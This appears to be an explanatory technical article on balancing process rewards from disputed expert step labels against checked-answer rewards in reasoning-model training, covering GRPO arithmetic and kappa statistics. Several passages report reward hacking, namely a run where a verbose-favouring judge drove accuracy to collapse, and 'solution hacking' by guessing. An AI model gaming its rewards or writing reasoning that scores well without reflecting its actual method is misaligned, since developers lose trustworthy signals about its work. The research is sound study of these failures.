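# Weighting Step Labels Against Checked Answers When Experts Disagree About the Steps

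## Two training signals: checked answers and judged steps

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Developers improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a procedure grades each attempt, and training makes attempts like the better-graded ones more likely. The grade can depend on the final answer, the steps, or both. In many fields, answers can be checked reliably but qualified people disagree about the steps, so developers have to decide how much the judged steps should count.

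A pathologist can settle a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, with a biopsy. Dermatologists usually reach the diagnosis earlier, by looking for visible patterns such as ulceration, branching blood vessels or a "spoke-wheel" structure. Matas, Serrano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MultiTask learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* that biopsy is the accepted ground truth for the diagnosis, but the patterns have none. For *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024) asked four dermatologists to label the same images. They agreed almost perfectly on the diagnosis but poorly on some of the patterns. When an AI system names the cancer and lists the patterns that support its diagnosis, a laboratory can therefore check the diagnosis, but the patterns rest on opinion.

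A competition mathematics problem comes with an answer key, and a programming task comes with a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used both. Its model had to put each mathematical answer in a marked box, where a rule could compare it with the key, and a compiler ran the model's programs against test cases. Neither check covers the reasoning that led to the result. A solution with the right answer may skip a justification or contain two errors that cancel, and two competent markers may grade it differently.

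### Terms

A *rollout* is one complete solution sampled from the model. An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer passes the check, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A *step label* is a judgment that one intermediate step is correct or that one observed feature is present.

Different studies give labellers different rules. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from the mistake onwards counted as incorrect, even if a later step was good in itself. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked labellers to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were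 subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea, and the researchers postponed deciding whether to count them as positive or negative.

A *process reward* is a training score given to the intermediate steps of a solution. Experts cannot supply it by hand during training because there are too many solutions. DeepSeek's first reasoning run used 512 rollouts at each of 10,400 training steps, or more than five million solutions. Developers therefore either write rules that check particular kinds of step or have a model do the scoring. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained on step labels to score the steps of new solutions, so it learns some version of whatever its labellers disputed.

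An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict from the text of a solution whether the final answer is right. A developer who has the answer key can compute the outcome reward by checking the answer, without an ORM. An ORM becomes useful for new problems that have no key.

### Choosing among solutions and training on scores

A developer can use a reward model without changing the reasoning model. In best-of-N, the developer samples N solutions to a problem, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step separately, so the developer has to choose how to combine the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the steps' probabilities of being correct, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 come to about 0.27, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's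 score. Other researchers use the lowest step score or the last one. On hard competition-style mathematics, Lightman and colleagues' PRM chose solutions better than their ORM did at every N they tried.

The other use is reinforcement learning, where the scores change the model itself. Errors in the scores do more damage here than in best-of-N, where an over-generous score leads to one bad pick. In training, the model comes to produce more of whatever earned the generous score. The measured reward can then rise without better performance at the intended task, which is called *reward hacking*. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, saw an extreme case when they trained a model only on another model's grades for its reasoning. Accuracy on olympiad problems rose to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. Then the solutions grew longer, because the judge gave higher grades to verbose ones. After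 step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward rose to its maximum.

That run had no outcome reward to constrain it, so it is weak evidence about a mixture. More broadly, however, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that PRMs often beat ORMs at selecting solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and outcome rewards sometimes do better. DeepSeek-AI avoided both kinds of learned reward model for its reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. A PRM that picks well from a hundred candidates may still be a poor training reward, so its weight in training has to be based on evidence about training.

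### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of that evidence comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate the model's expected score on a problem. GRPO instead uses the model's average score over several attempts at the problem. One round goes as follows.

1. Sample a group of G rollouts for the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, *DeepSeek-R1* 16.
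2. Give each rollout i a score rᵢ.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Update the model so that the tokens (the word fragments it writes) in rollouts with positive advantage become more likely and those in rollouts with negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

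Suppose two of eight rollouts have the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a careless line in a successful solution as strongly as the insight that solved the problem.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G answers is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 43% when p is 0.9 and G is 8. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) report an average of 44% for groups of eight across about 215,000 mathematics problems. The share also grows as a model improves. Tan and colleagues found that it rose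 from about 40% to 69% during outcome-only training.

Researchers disagree about the division in step 4. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces a bias to this division, which makes problems count differently depending on their difficulty. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, while another variant, DAPO, keeps it but discards the unanimous groups. This choice determines what the process weight can do.

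### Where the process reward enters

The simplest place is step 2. Each rollout gets a blended score,

r = (1 − λ) × outcome reward + λ × process reward,

where λ is the *process weight*. At λ = 0 only the answer counts and at λ = 1 only the steps do. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, use this form, with the weight written on the outcome instead. Other papers leave the outcome reward at full strength and add a multiple α of the process reward. Under standard GRPO the two forms are equivalent, with α = λ/(1 − λ), because step 4 removes any overall scale.

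A hypothetical group of four rollouts shows the effect. The process reward here is a score between 0 and 1 for how sound the steps are.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Process reward | Advantage at λ = 0 | at λ = 0.25 | at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer, sound steps | 1 | 1.0 | +1.00 | +1.23 | +1.49 |
| B: right answer, faulty steps | 1 | 0.2 | +1.00 | +0.72 | −0.44 |
| C: wrong answer, mostly sound steps | 0 | 0.8 | −1.00 | −0.79 | +0.20 |
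| D: wrong answer, faulty steps | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.16 | −1.25 |

At 0.25, the model learns to prefer A to B, and both right answers stay well ahead of both wrong ones. At 0.75, training pushes the model away from a right answer and towards a wrong one. A teacher might want this if C contains one slip in an otherwise good argument. But if C's 0.8 is one expert's opinion and a second expert would have given 0.2, the choice of expert decides whether the model learns to imitate a solution with a wrong answer.

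If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, a right answer scores at least 1 − λ and a wrong one at most λ, so a wrong answer can outrank a right one only when λ exceeds one half. Even when λ is below one half, a right answer with low step scores can fall below its group's average, and training then discourages it. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a correctness reward is added to other rewards.

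In unanimous groups, by contrast, the size of λ has almost no effect on the update. When every answer is right, the outcome part is the same for all rollouts and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, as Xu and colleagues show. What remains is λ times each rollout's difference from the average process reward. Step 4 then divides by a standard deviation that is also proportional to λ, so λ cancels. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a weight of 0.01 gives the same update as a weight of 0.9. Even if a developer picks a small λ to limit the influence of doubtful step labels, the step labels alone determine the update in these groups, which are perhaps half of the total.

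Dr. GRPO avoids this because, without the division, the update shrinks along with λ. Adding the process term after step 4 also avoids it. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which deals with models that operate computer screens, standardises the outcome and process rewards separately and gives the process part its own coefficient. Tan and colleagues also add two separately standardised advantages, with equal weight, but compute the process part only among rollouts with right answers. In these designs, changing the coefficient still changes the size of the update when all the answers agree. The same λ can therefore have different effects in two papers, so readers need the formula to interpret it.

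The blended score above assigns one number to every token in the rollout. *DeepSeekMath* has a version that applies the process reward step by step. It standardises each step's score against all the step scores in the group, then gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of the standardised scores from its own step to the end. A bad step therefore lowers the advantage of that step and the steps before it, but not of the steps after it.

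### Two aims that call for different weights

A developer may want more right answers, but may also want sound, readable reasoning because a doctor, a student or an auditor will rely on it. Uesato and colleagues measured errors in answers and reasoning separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which the reasoning contains at least one incorrect step. For example, one of their models wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" while working out how many face masks a man uses in two days, yet it reached the correct answer, 12.

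Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on final answers with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. Final-answer error was nearly the same, 23.5% against 22.3%, but trace error was 19.8% against 11.4%. The rates are out of date because they come from 2022 models on primary-school problems, but the gap between the two measures still matters. Uesato and colleagues expected it to be wider outside mathematics, where a model can more easily score well with bad reasoning.

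If right answers are all that matters, the process reward deserves weight only as long as it produces more right answers on problems kept out of training, which can be checked against the answer key. Nothing of value is lost if noisy labels drive λ to zero. If sound steps are also a goal, some loss of accuracy may be acceptable. For example, DeepSeek-AI's model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. Performance dropped slightly. A developer interested only in accuracy would have set that reward's weight to zero, but DeepSeek-AI kept the reward because people found the result easier to read.

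Judging whether a step is sound is harder than counting words in a language. This makes the second aim awkward in fields where experts disagree, because the disputed labels are used both to train the model and to evaluate it. Uesato and colleagues' 19.8% is an average over raters. It becomes 7.9% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong and 31.7% if one rater's objection is enough. The second aim also doesn't always require every step to be right. Matas and colleagues argue that a dermatologist needs only one telling pattern to confirm a basal cell carcinoma, so they judge their system's explanations mainly by whether it finds at least one.

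The final answer can be checked reliably, though not perfectly. Experts have labelled the steps, and their level of agreement is known, usually as kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance. Given κ, how large should λ be if the aim is more right answers, and how large if the aim is sound reasoning? How low must agreement fall before the step labels should carry no weight?

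## What a checked answer leaves unsettled

An answer key checks only the last line of a solution. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sorts the flaws behind right answers into four kinds, each with an example. One model answered a competition problem with no intermediate calculation. Another built its answer on the unjustified assumption that a function had the values f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1. A third calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.31758, when the sum is about 3.847. A fourth misread the notation for a tower of factorials. Such mistakes can go undetected because a final answer contains so little information. For example, if a question asks only for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, the wrong value and the right one both give 3.

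Sometimes every statement in a solution is true and the reasoning still doesn't establish the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "solution hacking". The model guesses, searches for or recalls a candidate answer, checks that it fits some of the conditions, and never rules out the alternatives. One model wrote, as its fallback, "I will bet on a small solution I missed."

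People can disagree about whether a shortcut is a fault. One example from Ren and colleagues asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until a run of primes matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using the number theory the problem was meant to exercise. But the match proves the answer, since a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Labellers would therefore pass this solution if they check steps for truth but fail it if they check for the intended method.

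### How often right answers hide faulty steps

The best-known figures come from *PROCESSBENCH* (2024), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues. Experts looked for the first error in solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. These figures are for solutions whose final answer was right.

| Problem set | Difficulty | Right answers examined | With a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | primary-school word problems | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
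| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The rates exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, nearly all because the experts could not agree on them. Every model had higher rates on harder problems, and no single model stood out.

Part of the rise may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model solves an easy problem soundly in 60% of its attempts and reaches the right answer by luck in another 2%, so about 3% of its right answers are unsound. On a hard problem that it solves soundly in only 2% of attempts, the same 2% of lucky answers makes up half of its right answers. If this is the explanation, a stronger model will have a smaller share of unsound right answers on the same problems, but the share will stay high on problems it can barely solve, which are also those where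 it has the most to learn from training.

Newer models also reach right answers by faulty reasoning, though the figures for them are rougher. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 questions for which a weaker model had only ever reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions give much higher rates than an ordinary set would.

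Ren and colleagues covered more models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi-K3. Their automatic detector flagged 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers as hacked, depending on the model, with GPT-5.5 at 21% and Kimi-K3 at 11%. The rate rose from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

The published hack rates are described as lower bounds because the detector found only 61% of the hacks that human experts confirmed in a test sample. But it also flagged about 17% of the solutions the experts passed, a figure calculated from its 75.4% agreement with them. Where hacks are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the missed hacks, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

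Other tests of model judges also call for caution. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted errors in 720 solutions and had three models judge them. Changing a number in the reasoning while leaving the final answer correct had no measurable effect on any judge's acceptance rate. Changing only the final number cut acceptance by 75 percentage points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6. When the reasoning was also changed to match the wrong answer, acceptance recovered to 25% and 54%. These judges were mostly detecting a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. On engineering problems, *EngTrace* (2025) reports that only 7 of the 15 errors a judge flagged in solutions with right answers were real. The expert labels in ProcessBench are therefore stronger evidence, even though the models are old.

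Test suites for code have a different weakness. They check a finite list of inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. A leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by four is correct for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but wrong for 2100. If the suite tests only the first three years, the outcome reward is mistaken, whereas a badly reasoned mathematics solution that passes its check still ends in the right answer. A reviewer who reads the code could notice the missing rule, but a test for 2100 would also catch it, without anyone having to judge the steps.

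Training on answers alone still favors sound steps to some extent. If a sound method gives the right answer 90% of the time and a shortcut 30%, the sound method earns three times the reward on average. This advantage disappears when the shortcut works just as often, which is most likely when answers are short and easy to test. Ren and colleagues found that such problems were especially prone to hacking.

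### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues made the first full comparison of the two signals, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. The gap in trace error described earlier between answer-only training and imitation of human solutions was measured without a reward model. Uesato and colleagues then added an ORM, and a PRM trained on 9,856 human step labels from 1,560 solutions. Each could pick the best of 96 sampled solutions or supply the reward for further training.

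| How the model was trained | Reward model that picked the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
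| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Feedback on the steps was associated with fewer reasoning errors at similar accuracy, but the human step labels added surprisingly little. A reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well as one trained on step labels, and the differences between them are far smaller than the disagreement between raters. For example, the 4.4% in the table becomes 0.6% or 8.3%, depending on how raters' objections are counted.

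Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM learned to judge steps because recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The paper warns that this may depend on the subject, because wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics. ProcessBench's 3.5% suggests that this claim about mathematics holds fairly well for GSM8K, but its other rates suggest that it holds poorly for harder problems.

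Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems, a stronger base model (GPT-4) and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and a simple majority vote 61.3%.

This was not a clean comparison. The two reward models had learned from different solutions: labellers had concentrated on convincing wrong answers for the PRM, while the ORM had a set ten times larger, sampled evenly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the training solutions were identical and only the labels differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so their large PRM supplied them. They trained three series of small reward models:

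- one on the large PRM's label for each step, up to the first error;
- one on the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution;
- one on whether the final answer matched the key.

Training on step labels worked best at every training set size, and training on the large PRM's overall verdict worked better than training on the answer key. The design separates two advantages: the overall verdict rejects right answers with bad reasoning, which the key accepts, and step labels also show where the first error is.

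The control has a serious limit for disputed labels, though, because all its labels came from one model that applied one standard throughout. The experiment therefore measures the value of step labels only when labellers do not disagree. It also tests only the selection of solutions, since Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### When outcomes are enough in principle

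Experiments compare particular methods, so a better way of learning from answers might close the gap. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether a learner that sees only outcomes necessarily needs much more data. In their setup, each of a solution's H steps earns a reward. Process data list every reward, while outcome data give only the total. The learner uses a fixed set of N solutions written by an earlier version of the model.

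Their method looks for a step-reward function whose totals best fit the observed totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new policy (a rule for choosing steps) is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / N ),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, between how often the new policy takes a step in a situation and how often the old data contain it. If C is bounded, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H. Those factors can matter in practice: under this bound, twice as many steps can require eight times as much data.

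The result is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel out in the total. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same situation. If the estimates for the steps before that situation were wrong by varying amounts, the totals would vary too, which would show up as a poor fit.

Language models rarely meet this condition with a C small enough to be useful. The "situation" in a written solution is all the text so far, which by the last step is the whole solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that token-level coverage essentially becomes coverage of complete solutions. A new policy that is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps is about a million times as likely to write the full sequence. Learning from step rewards depends on the same C, so the equivalence still holds, but both guarantees become very weak.

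The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards that matter. An answer check gives full marks to a right answer with faulty steps, so its score is not the sum of how sound each step was. The equivalence applies when the aim is to get more right answers, but it provides no way to work out from the answer key how sound the steps were.

A second theorem concerns step rewards that need no expert. The *advantage* of a step is how much it changes the expected final reward when a reference policy finishes the solution. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantage function as the process reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Using the expected final reward itself, known as the Q-function, can lead to a worse policy.

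Two hypothetical solutions to the same problem show how the scores differ. The reference policy starts with a 40% chance of success.

| Solution | Chance of success after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of the chances | Sum of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.20, 0.50, 1 | 1.70 | −0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Wrong answer | 0.80, 0.95, 0 | 1.75 | 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.95 = −0.40 |

Adding up the chances gives the wrong answer a slightly higher total, because it looked promising for longer. Adding up the advantages gives the right answer the higher total, because they always sum to the final result minus the starting chance. The learner can use the advantages to see which steps helped, but a lucky guess that leads to the right answer also gets a large positive advantage.

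### Does the claimed separation conflict with the theorem?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that step labels reduce the number of examples needed to train a verifier, which judges whether a solution is correct. For solutions of n steps, a learner with only final answers would need about n/ln n times as many examples as one with step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The claim applies when models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps.

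The two claims are compatible because the ratio n/ln n is smaller than n and so fits within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow. Guo makes this point and adds that the thesis is about training a verifier, while the earlier theorem is about learning a policy.

The larger problem is that the bounds in the thesis do not establish the separation. With T examples, the thesis puts the verifier's error at no more than d × n × ln(T/n)/T for step labels and no less than d × n × ln(T)/T for answers alone, where d measures the complexity of the models and n is the number of steps. The factor n cancels when the bounds are compared, and with 10,000 examples and 20 steps they differ by a factor of only about 1.5. A version of the proof in the appendix has the logarithm on the other side and does not even show that answers require more examples.

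Guo also reports an experiment on MATH, in which answer-only training needed 4.8 times as many examples. The formula predicts 5.4 for solutions of that average length, or 4.1 after allowing for errors in the step labels. This is useful evidence that step labels can save data, but results at a single average length cannot show how the saving grows with the number of steps.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger counterweight, and all three people who proved the equivalence theorem helped write it. It covers learners that gather their own data. Outcome rewards are again nearly as good as step rewards when a related measure of coverage is small. But Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems, with rewards that depend on d unknown numbers, where a learner with step rewards needs on the order of d² attempts and a learner with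 only outcome rewards needs exponentially many in d. Coverage in these problems must be very poor, because otherwise the first result would rule out the gap. The constructions prove that step rewards can have a large advantage, but not that they commonly do, since nobody has shown that mathematics or diagnosis resembles these problems.

### What step labels can add

The clearest potential gain from step labels is faster learning on long problems. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and any faulty step ruins the answer. It solves a ten-step problem in 35% of attempts, so a group of 16 rollouts almost always contains a right answer. It solves a 30-step problem in 4% of attempts, so half of all groups contain no right answer, and a model trained with outcome-only GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Step labels could still distinguish a rollout that failed at step 3 from one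 that failed at step 28. This advantage shrinks as the model improves and right answers become common, and it matters only if the labels locate the errors correctly.

The other gain, a check on whether the reasoning is sound, does not shrink in the same way. Checking answers cannot expose bad reasoning that leads to a right answer, however many rollouts the developer samples, so somebody has to judge the steps or write a rule that does. However, training on visible reasoning may make it less informative, because a model can learn to write steps that score well without changing how it reaches its answers.

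Wrong labels undermine both gains. Some train the model to fix errors that don't exist, and others mark unsound reasoning as correct. Developers seldom know the correct labels, so they have to estimate how often labels are wrong from how often the experts disagree.

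## What kappa reveals about errors in the labels

Two experts who label at random will still agree some of the time. If each marks 80% of steps "correct" without reading them, they will give the same label to 68% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own rate of using each label but applied the labels independently of the other rater. The table below uses hypothetical counts from Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, with the ratings changed to step labels.

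| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: incorrect | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 of the 100 steps, so Pₒ is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. In another of Gwet's examples, the raters also agree on 80 items, but each uses the two labels equally often. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and κ is 0.60.

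Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, gives kappa a more concrete meaning. When the raters use "correct" equally often, κ is the probability that B accepts a step A accepted minus the probability that B accepts a step A rejected. In the table, these probabilities are 70/80 = 0.875 and 10/20 = 0.5, so κ is again 0.375.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes two relatives of kappa that can handle more than two raters. Fleiss's kappa averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, and computes chance agreement from how often the panel as a whole used each label. It requires the same number of labels on every item. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others, for example by counting positive against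 negative as worse than positive against neutral.

Many papers describe their kappas using the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). It calls agreement "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". Researchers who label language data often require 0.8 instead. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces that rule to a remark by Klaus Krippendorff about correlations between hand-coded variables, which is a different use from training a model. Both scales are conventions, and neither gives the share of labels that are wrong.

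### From agreement to an error rate

Estimating an error rate from kappa requires a model of how the raters produce their labels. Suppose every step is either correct or incorrect, and the prevalence π is the share that are correct. Each rater accepts a share *a* of the correct steps and a share *f* of the incorrect ones. Suppose also that the raters' errors are independent, given whether the step is correct.

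Youden's index is J = a − f. Cicchetti (2015) writes it in the equivalent medical form, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, in *On the Relationship between the Reliability and Accuracy of Bio-Behavioral Diagnoses*. J is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Kappa then follows in four steps.

1. Each rater says "correct" at the rate q = πa + (1 − π)f.
2. Both say "correct" on a share πa² + (1 − π)f² of the steps.
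3. Two unrelated raters would both say "correct" on q² of them. Subtracting this leaves an excess of π(1 − π)J².
4. The excess agreement on "incorrect" is the same size, so Pₒ − Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)J². The denominator, 1 − Pₑ, is 2q(1 − q).

Dividing one by the other gives the formula that Kraemer derived:

κ = π(1 − π)J² / [q(1 − q)].

J appears squared because the raters agree beyond chance only by way of the truth, and each of them tracks it imperfectly.

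In the simplest case, half the steps are correct and raters make both kinds of error at the same rate *e*. Then q is 0.5, J is 1 − 2e, and the formula simplifies to κ = J². The error rate of a single rater's labels is therefore e = (1 − √κ)/2.

| κ | Landis and Koch's word | J | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | slight | 0.20 | 40% |
| 0.25 | fair | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.46 | moderate | 0.68 | 16% |
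| 0.69 | substantial | 0.83 | 8.5% |

Silva-Clavería and colleagues cite kappas from 0.04 to 0.46 for visible features of skin lesions. An expert's label is little better than a coin flip at 0.04, but about five labels in six are right at 0.46, which is better than the word "moderate" suggests.

Because J is squared, kappa doesn't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two experts who were each wrong 84% of the time would have a κ of 0.46, the same as two who were each right 84% of the time. Trained experts are unlikely to be wrong that often across all steps, but they may well be on a particular kind of step.

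Unequal errors also distort the estimate. Suppose two lenient markers accept every correct step and half of the wrong ones. Their κ is 0.33, which the simple formula converts to an error rate of 21%. The true rate is 25%, and every error is a wrong step that a marker accepted. A developer who wants to catch bad reasoning would care more about this leniency than about the four-point underestimate.

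### Rare features and mostly correct steps

Prevalence has a much larger effect. The next table shows kappa at different prevalences for raters who are 90% accurate on both positive and negative cases, so J is 0.8 and they agree on 82% of cases at every prevalence. Most of the kappas come from Gwet, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Prevalence of the feature | κ | "Present" labels that are right |
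|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.39 | 50% |
| 6.9% | 0.31 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.07 | 8% |

The 6.9% row matches the spoke-wheel pattern, which Silva-Clavería and colleagues count in 14 of their 204 lesions. They suggest that the dermatologists' kappa for this pattern was low partly because it is rare. Putting the row's kappa of 0.31 into the simple formula would give an error rate of 22%, more than twice the true 10%. Kappa is also low when almost all steps are correct: if 95% are, labellers who are 90% accurate will have a kappa of only 0.25.

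Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Gwet thinks that accurate raters should score well at any prevalence and proposes another coefficient, AC₁, which is 0.74 in the 10% row. Kraemer calculates that even raters who are 95% accurate in both directions get a κ of 0.448 at 5% prevalence, and replies in effect that a low value can reflect the population rather than a fault in the raters. The last column of the table supports Kraemer's view when the labels will be used for training, because most of the "present" labels for a rare pattern can be false alarms even if the raters are careful. But Gwet's complaint is fair if the aim is to find the raters' error rate, because κ does not determine it unless the prevalence is known.

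Raw agreement avoids the problem if raters make both kinds of error at the same rate, e. They then agree on a share (1 − e)² + e² of the items at any prevalence, so e = (1 − √(2Pₒ − 1))/2. Agreement of 82% correctly gives an error rate of 10%. But equal error rates are least plausible for rare features. Two raters who always answer "absent" agree every time, so the formula puts their error rate at zero even though they miss every case.

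Two raters don't supply enough information to estimate their error rates. Even if both have the same error rates, there are three unknowns (*a*, *f* and π), and the expected table of their labels contains only two independent numbers. With three raters there are seven independent numbers, enough to estimate the prevalence and two error rates for each rater. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews methods of this kind. These estimates still rest on the assumption that errors are independent.

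Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, advise measuring agreement in a population where the feature being rated is about as common as it will be in use. A kappa for step labels measured on convincing wrong solutions, which Lightman and colleagues' labellers concentrated on, may therefore not apply to ordinary rollouts.

### Shared mistakes, different standards and missing facts

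Experts who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two markers may both accept a division by a quantity that could be zero. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, note that raters who assess the same patients tend to make correlated judgments, but that earlier simulations of agreement treated those judgments as independent.

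Suppose two markers are each wrong about 20% of a balanced set of steps. If their errors are independent, κ is 0.36 and the simple formula recovers the 20%. Now suppose half of each marker's errors fall on the same misleading steps. κ rises to 0.64 and the estimated error rate drops to 10%, though neither marker has become more accurate. The formula reflects only the errors they make separately, so if they made all their errors together, κ would be 1 and the estimated error rate would be zero.

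Software that suggests a label can have the same effect. Suppose the software is also wrong 20% of the time, and each marker accepts its suggestion without checking it on half of the steps. Kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.52, which implies an error rate of 14%, but the true rate is still 20%. Kappa is therefore more informative when the markers worked without seeing suggestions or each other's labels.

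Different standards, by contrast, lower kappa. Landis and Koch examined how two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, classified 149 patients who might have multiple sclerosis. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of them certain cases and the New Orleans neurologist 44, and they agreed on 38 of these. Comparing "certain" with all other classifications combined gives a kappa of 0.34. If all 44 had been among the 84, so that the two differed only in how much evidence they required, kappa would still have been only 0.49. Treating the observed disagreement as random error would suggest that about a fifth of the labels were mistakes, but a shared definition of "certain" might remove much of the disagreement.

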